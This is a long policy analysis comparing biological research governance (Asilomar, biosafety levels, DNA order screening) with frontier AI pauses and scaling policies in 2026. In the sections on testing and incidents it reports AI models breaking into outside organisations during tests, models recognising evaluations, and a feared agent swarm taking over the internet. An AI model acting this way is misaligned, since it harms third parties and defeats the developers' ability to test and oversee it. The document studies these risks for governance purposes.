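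Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside, and even less about whether added DNA would help them. The main advance was that scientists realised they could limit the spread by developing bacteria and plasmids that would hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Some experiments stayed off limits, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

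NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that received NIH funding had to follow them, and most companies said they would do so voluntarily. A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on the rules and on unfamiliar experiments, while a committee at each institution checked local work. Researchers and institutions that broke the rules could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants.

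NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In one set of experiments, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH loosened many requirements from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. It also added more members from outside science to the national committee.

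### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and many of those laboratories depended on NIH. The scientists who stood to gain most from ignoring the pause had signed the letter, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. The list of deferred experiments was short and defined them by the materials they used, so a biologist could tell beforehand whether an experiment was on it. Biologists also had plenty of other interesting work to do in the meantime.

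Academic biologists also had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, because they would have had to publish the result to get credit for it, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

Commercial competition began soon afterwards. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. By 1978, Genentech was competing with university groups to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH rules for human DNA were so strict that a Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically instead, which avoided those restrictions, and they succeeded first.

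Berg doubted in 2008 that scientists could repeat what they had done. He wrote that most researchers in the field had worked for public institutions in the 1970s, so they could speak without worrying about an employer's commercial interests.

### The narrow agenda

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study how societies govern science, argued in 2015 that Asilomar was a poor model for later technologies. The organisers had treated genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons, the deliberate release of modified organisms and the ethics of altering human beings. Experts had thus decided which questions counted before anyone else could take part. Senator Edward Kennedy had made a similar complaint in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

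Leaving out weapons looks especially bad in hindsight. At about that time, the Soviet government was starting a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This was close to what the letter had asked academic scientists not to do.

Defenders of the meeting answer that a few days was only enough to settle a question the participants understood. A debate about weapons and human genetics would probably have produced no rules, and the proceedings were not secret, because journalists were in the room. This is a good defence of the meeting, but a weaker defence of leaving the public out of what followed. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of local residents to review them. The review delayed the experiments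 by several months, but the panel recommended letting them proceed with some extra safeguards.

AI companies that design their own pause can narrow the agenda in the same way. They are likely to focus on stolen models and agents that escape control, and to leave out job losses and their own growing power.

### Two later pauses in biology

In October 2014, the United States government paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research that would probably make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers had already made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and several federal laboratories had recently mishandled dangerous microbes. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them.

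The government said it would lift the pause once it had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy, which took three years. From December 2017 the health department reviewed proposals for research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen, but it had examined only three by early 2023. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before that policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the new one was ready. The replacement was due within 120 days but had not appeared by the end of 2025.

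Much of the difficulty lies in defining what to pause. Berg's committee defined its pause by the genetic material an experiment used, whereas the 2014 pause depended on what an experiment would probably do to a virus, which scientists and officials could disagree about in good faith. In 2016, NIH decided that bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan fell outside the pause, a judgement that critics still attack. A ban on training AI models that "could help to make a weapon" would have the same problem. A limit on compute is easier to apply, but compute is a less accurate measure of danger.

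The call not to build mirror life is closer to the 1974 letter. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

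This pause has required researchers to give up little so far. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, the scientists thought it at least ten years away, and no company sells one. Researchers may still make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, is a harder case because it would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. In contrast, a pause on frontier AI would require the companies that sell the models to stop making something that already earns them billions.

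### Letters about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held an AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The conference produced 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Leaders of AI laboratories agreed to them, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. But the principles did not identify any work to stop, so a laboratory could endorse them and carry on as before.

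In March 2023 the institute asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, also said that developers should build powerful AI only when they had good reason to believe it would do good and they could manage its risks. This condition was stricter than Berg's, but it came with no meeting or committee to decide when developers had met it, and the laboratories kept training their models.

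The Centre for the Governance of AI published a more precise scheme later that year. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on it and tell its rivals, who would also pause similar work until there were adequate safeguards. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The scheme has a clear trigger, which the 2023 letter lacked, but it relies on tests that a model may be able to distinguish from ordinary use.

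In July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that 1,224 employees signed it and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees were requesting the ability to slow down, not a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. Berg's committee could ask for an immediate halt because its members already knew how to stop, while the AI employees were asking for help developing the means to slow down.

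Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also thought that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

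That is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause is for, though it applies better to alignment research than to everything else. Governments could also have used the time since 2023 to write laws and train inspectors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI gave more details in August and, according to the Associated Press, announced a wider pause in September after further incidents. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, did not follow a particular incident.

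| Pause | Work affected | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for models it planned to release; its largest planned run also waited until 28 August | After two weeks for the first; once stronger controls were in place for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident in its additional safeguards |
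| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors | 14 days after training |

Unlike the 2017 principles, these pauses required the companies to give something up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by more than six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation") reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Small-scale research continued.

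Critics doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the training start. In October, shortly before it listed its shares, Anthropic had told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. The critic accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough to resume. METR's evaluators could confirm the dates but could not decide when the pause ends.

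The waiting period has a clearer end, and Amodei wants Congress to lengthen it to 60 to 90 days and apply it to every frontier company. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human help. If each model had to wait before it could help build the next, a 14-day rule would still allow up to 26 generations a year, while a 60-day rule would allow six and a 90-day rule four, however fast the models worked. The longer wait would therefore meaningfully limit the pace of self-improvement, whereas Anthropic's current one is mostly practice for such a rule.

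Companies could still use older models to do research during the wait, and could use the new model for safety work. They would have to separate safety work from work on capabilities, and the line between them is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### Rivalry and the missing condition

The Axios article compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do. The biologists of 1974 also competed, but they risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company may lose customers and investors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of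 a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Companies could try to stop together, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely, and that policymakers could give such cooperation clearer protection. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws want the companies to act anyway. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

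The wider politics are worse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. The Soviet scientists at Asilomar could join the consensus partly because nobody was asking them to accept second place. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Elon Musk, who backed the essay, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face attack began during a company's own tests.

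A law could make restraint compulsory for all competing American AI developers at once, as NIH funding did in biology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such a law, though he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training or release if it crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") notes that he suggests no values for them.

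Those values would be the most important part of the law because they would determine when work stopped and when it could resume. Setting them would be harder than it was for Asilomar's participants, who could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable test to show that a model is safe to build on.

It is still unclear how much of this disagreement is about rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part. If he would, better verification could bring him into agreement with the campaigners for a pause. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether developers can build advanced AI safely at all, which an agreement with China would not resolve.

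## Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

The Asilomar idea of matching precautions to risk grew into the four biosafety levels (BSL) that laboratories in many countries now use. Anthropic borrowed the scheme for AI models in 2023 and has since given up much of it. Biosafety specialists would recognise some of Anthropic's reasons for doing so, but the rest come from competition between AI companies.

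### How a laboratory chooses its level

The official American biosafety manual comes from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Each biosafety level adds precautions to those of the level below it.

| Level | Typical microbe | Added practices | Added equipment | Added building features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Washing hands, no food or drink | Coats and gloves | A door and a sink |
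| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Training on the particular microbe, restricted access | Ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create mist | Self-closing doors, a way to sterilise waste |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | All open work inside a cabinet | Respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air | Isolated zone with its own filtered air and waste treatment |

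The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Biologists first place a microbe in one of four risk groups, according to how serious a disease it causes and whether the disease can be prevented or treated. Risk groups correlate with biosafety levels but are not equivalent to them, according to guidance from the University of Illinois. HIV, for example, is in the second-highest risk group, but hospitals test patients' blood for it at BSL-2. The manual recommends BSL-3 for growing the virus in large or concentrated amounts.

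Staff therefore also consider the hazards of the procedure, such as a centrifuge that could spray a fine mist into the air. They choose a level and any extra precautions, and a biosafety specialist or committee reviews the choice. Staff then check that people have the necessary skills and that the equipment works, and they repeat the assessment when the work changes.

WHO, the UN's health agency, found that many people skipped this reasoning and assumed that a microbe's risk group determined the laboratory's level. WHO dropped the numbered levels from the 2020 edition of its manual, which instead starts from an assessment of the particular job.

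In either system, staff usually know the hazard before they start, because the microbe has already made people ill. An exception occurred in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and unexpectedly produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice.

### Who checks the laboratory

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is an advisory document, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation. The legally binding rules come from other sources. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, with their local review committees, still bind the institutions that NIH funds. A separate federal law covers several dozen especially dangerous microbes and toxins called select agents. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register, let the government vet its staff and accept inspections.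 Inspectors can suspend its registration, and some violations are crimes.

A private laboratory that takes no federal money and holds no select agents faces much less scrutiny. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with containers labelled as containing dangerous pathogens.

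### Anthropic's copy

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the leading chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to some extent. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it had an ASL-3 model.

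The policy set capability thresholds, which are abilities dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic would run capability evaluations, which test for those abilities, every three months or whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would not continue to train or deploy it without the required safeguards.

At first the company used "ASL" for both a model and the precautions around it, roughly the confusion that WHO had complained about. In October 2024 the company limited the term to safeguards. Capability thresholds then corresponded to risk groups, and ASLs to biosafety levels.

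### A virus and a model

Suppose a laboratory wants to test drugs against the SARS virus, which infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. The staff know beforehand that the virus can spread through the air, that it often kills and that there is no licensed vaccine. They also know that growing it will produce far more virus than a patient's sample contains. The manual recommends BSL-3 for this work. The virus is also a select agent, so the laboratory must register before receiving it.

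Anthropic could test how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was only after building it. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them in May 2025, which was the first use of that level. The safeguards included programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's servers, which would slow the theft of the model's weights.

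Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was many users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect that risk. The argument is fair for biological weapons, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a standard just before it has to meet it.

The bigger problem with AI is that a model's weights exist before its test results arrive, so a thief could take them or employees could put the model to work in the meantime. Biologists often have a similar problem with unidentified samples, and they usually start with stricter precautions and relax them once they know more. An AI developer could likewise treat every new frontier model as if it had crossed the next threshold until tests suggested otherwise. This would be expensive, but much of the money would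 go to security that the company will need soon anyway.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which assigns levels to abilities instead of safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table compares some of OpenAI's thresholds with those in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

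| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | High: gives novices meaningful help |
| Help with new ones | Can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need | Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
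| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in pace because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable assistant. Critical: for example, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |

A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's framework therefore most resembles a biosafety manual at the Critical level, because a microbe is dangerous from the moment someone starts to grow it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI first applied its upper levels as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

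### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this structure. Its policy now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to carrying out alone. Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has.

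One of its reasons is technical. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", because it did not know which tests would detect a new danger or which safeguards would work. In March 2025, it had already stopped defining each level in advance, since dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. A developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe enough, much like a safety case. The WHO critics of numbered levels would probably sympathise. CDC also bases its manual on risk assessment because no document could list every combination of hazard and precaution.

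The other reason is competition. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument has no good parallel in biosafety. Nobody would let a laboratory grow Ebola in an ordinary room because a rival was doing so. The argument still deserves to be taken seriously, because a careful AI company that stops work may lose influence over what everyone builds next, whereas a careful laboratory that stops does not make a careless one more dangerous. Unfortunately, careless developers can use the argument too. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without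 comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also applies if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's measures are worse. Neither condition covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which is the most worrying situation.

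Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, gave the change as one of his reasons for distrusting Anthropic, saying that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei replied by listing costly safety measures the company had taken, such as delaying its Mythos model and blocking many biology questions. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company postponed some launches in November because its safeguards were not strong enough, although no pledge required it to. That makes the reply partly convincing, but a pledge is most useful when the people in charge would rather not keep it.

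### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

The AI research threshold shows that a level can be hard to apply even when a company wants to apply it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold then in force. It admitted that confirming this was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The new threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow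 it down enough to keep the overall pace the same.

In November METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether progress had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

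Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. According to a document from the day before, its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. In an earlier filing, described in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately.

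Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to do everything it thinks the industry should do. For example, it recommends security roughly good enough to stop the best-resourced states, but in its own plan it promises research projects towards that goal. This is like a laboratory moving to BSL-4 microbes while still researching how to build a BSL-4 room.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which adds to the doubt about test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that this may be more common than the company believes. Biologists can become more confident in a measurement of a virus by repeating it, but repeating a test may not help with a model that recognises it, because the model may recognise every repeat.

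### Escapes from laboratories and from tests

Biosafety levels have reduced risk without eliminating accidents. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike analysed 3,921 laboratory infections from around the world and found that fewer than one in five came from a recorded accident. In the other cases, people usually learned of a failure only because someone fell ill.

More recent figures are lower, though they come from different methods. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. Many infections go unpublished, so the true totals are certainly higher. American laboratories must report incidents with select agents, so those records are more complete. Between 2004 and 2010, the laboratories reported 11 infections among the roughly 10,000 people who had access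 each year, and none of the 11 died or infected anyone else.

The worst failures often happened at the boundary between a dangerous area and an ordinary one. In Beijing in 2004, researchers took SARS virus out of a high-containment laboratory and worked with it in an ordinary one, wrongly believing they had killed it. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near the Pirbright research site in England, probably through leaking drains. The organisations involved had known the drains needed work but had not agreed on who would pay. The ministry that licensed the site was also a major customer of its government laboratory, and an official review recommended moving inspections to an independent regulator.

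The AI incidents of 2026 also involved a failed boundary, the one around a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. A Meta model got into another company after a testing firm accidentally left it with internet access, and Google's Gemini got into three companies in May.

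Three organisations in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but developers run so many tests that there are still victims. The incidents were also discovered late, as Pike's infections were. Google disclosed its cases in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*.

A virus has to physically leave the lab to infect people outside, but one wrong network setting can let an AI agent do damage elsewhere while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can shut down the agent as soon as it notices the problem, though, which nobody can do to a virus that has started to spread. The developer loses this advantage if someone steals the weights. Shutting down an agent also depends on noticing the problem, so an AI containment standard should probably emphasize monitoring as much as isolation.

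### Writing and grading one's own rules

CDC and NIH published six editions of their manual between 1984 and 2020. Potts writes in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that work on the latest edition began in 2015 and that more than 200 specialists contributed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, and the company publishes a record of its changes, but some of them made the rules easier to satisfy. In 2025, its threshold for advanced biological weapons was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The current threshold is the ability to replace a world-leading specialist, which looks like a higher bar.

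The company has been similarly candid about its compliance, but has also made decisions that suited it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company made this change on its own authority, whereas a university laboratory that missed a deadline would need someone else's approval for a longer one.

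Anthropic has given outsiders some role in the grading. If a report on a highly capable model omits information that a safety researcher would need, at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the full version and comment publicly. Such reviewers can contradict the company, as METR did over the July models. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether development goes ahead, and they can proceed despite a critical review.

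Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Biosafety committees already do something like this without a fixed list of answers, so flexible rules do not require developers to judge their own compliance. The committees have an easier job because they can look up what is known about a microbe. An AI regulator would often have to judge a model that nobody, including its developer, understood well, but it would not have a commercial interest in selling the model.

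## Screening DNA orders and checking who gets compute and models

Biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory, but much of the DNA that biologists use now comes from outside it. A researcher sends a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. This process, called DNA synthesis, lets people build some viruses without a sample. Scientists first made the poliovirus genome this way in 2002, for about $300,000. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP, puts the cost of the same material today at under $1,000.

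EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. A single fragment is generally harmless, but a skilled person could use fragments to reconstruct a virus or make another microbe more dangerous. Biosecurity specialists have since focused on the order, because it shows what the customer wants and who the customer is. The IFP guide compares more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising.

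### How a provider screens an order

The provider's software compares each stretch of the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous microbes and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, a stretch was a "sequence of concern" if its best match was a regulated microbe or toxin, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The framework exempted sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism. Without this exemption, the software would keep flagging ordinary genes that harmless bacteria share with dangerous relatives.

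The provider also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent rules share two tiers of checks. Every customer must prove their identity, but only those who order a sequence of concern must show they are a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. A virologist at a known institute who wants an influenza gene for vaccine research should pass after a few questions, but someone with a new account, a home address and no research record might not.

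The provider then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. It may report a suspicious customer to the authorities, and it keeps a record that could help investigators trace misused DNA to its buyer. Under British guidance, providers should also ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

### What is binding in late 2026

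Five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government published its own voluntary guidance a year later. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the consortium's protocol useful but largely an honour system. His company sells synthetic DNA, and its industry is asking for enforceable rules.

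The Biden administration's 2024 framework made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that researchers buy DNA only from providers that declared they screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, providers would check stretches of 200 bases from April 2025 and stretches of 50 from October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

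NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 bases with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

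Other countries have less. The table draws on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, and, for the international standard, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

| Where | Rule | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Yes, in stages, on recipients of federal life sciences funding; not on purely private buyers |
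| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | No; ministers were considering a law in August 2026 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, covering everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Not yet; lawmakers expect to adopt it in 2027 |
| China | No national screening rule, though large firms such as BGI follow the consortium's protocol | No |
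| International | Technical standard of 2024 (ISO 20688-2) | No country has to adopt it |

The American rule also affects suppliers abroad, because the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. The IFP guide mentions a German provider that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

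Two bills in Congress would cover every gene synthesis provider. One would direct the commerce secretary to make all providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. An open letter in June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

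### Ways around DNA screening

Roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and a buyer refused by one can try another. The IFP guide still argues that screening by 80 per cent of providers would be enough to reduce the risk substantially. In its model, an attacker whose order is refused may be caught or discouraged, and otherwise tries again. A simplified version, which shows why coverage matters, assumes that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, that the attacker picks providers at random, and that each refusal has a 50 per cent chance of ending the attempt.

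| Providers that screen | Chance that one order gets through | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

These percentages depend on the assumptions, and 44 per cent is not reassuring. The full model gives a better result because it also counts attackers who are too afraid of an investigation to order. More importantly, if the attacker knows which companies don't screen, the chance of success is close to 100 per cent in every row but the last. The guide therefore warns governments against publishing lists of providers that screen. This advice will be hard to follow under the new American policy, since thousands of researchers need to know which suppliers are certified.

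According to IFP, some providers don't screen because they think the risk is small and because the benefits go mostly to society. Even a modest cost can therefore put them off. The software is cheap or free, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14 and a typical gene costs $70 to $210, so a company that skips the check can undercut competitors that do it. In one study, using AI to gather the information reduced the cost of a check to $1.18, less than 2 per cent of the price of even the cheapest typical order. That considerably weakens the case against mandatory screening, although a flagged order can still take a lot of staff time.

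Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, bypassing mail-order providers. The November policy requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not cover the many machines already in use, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

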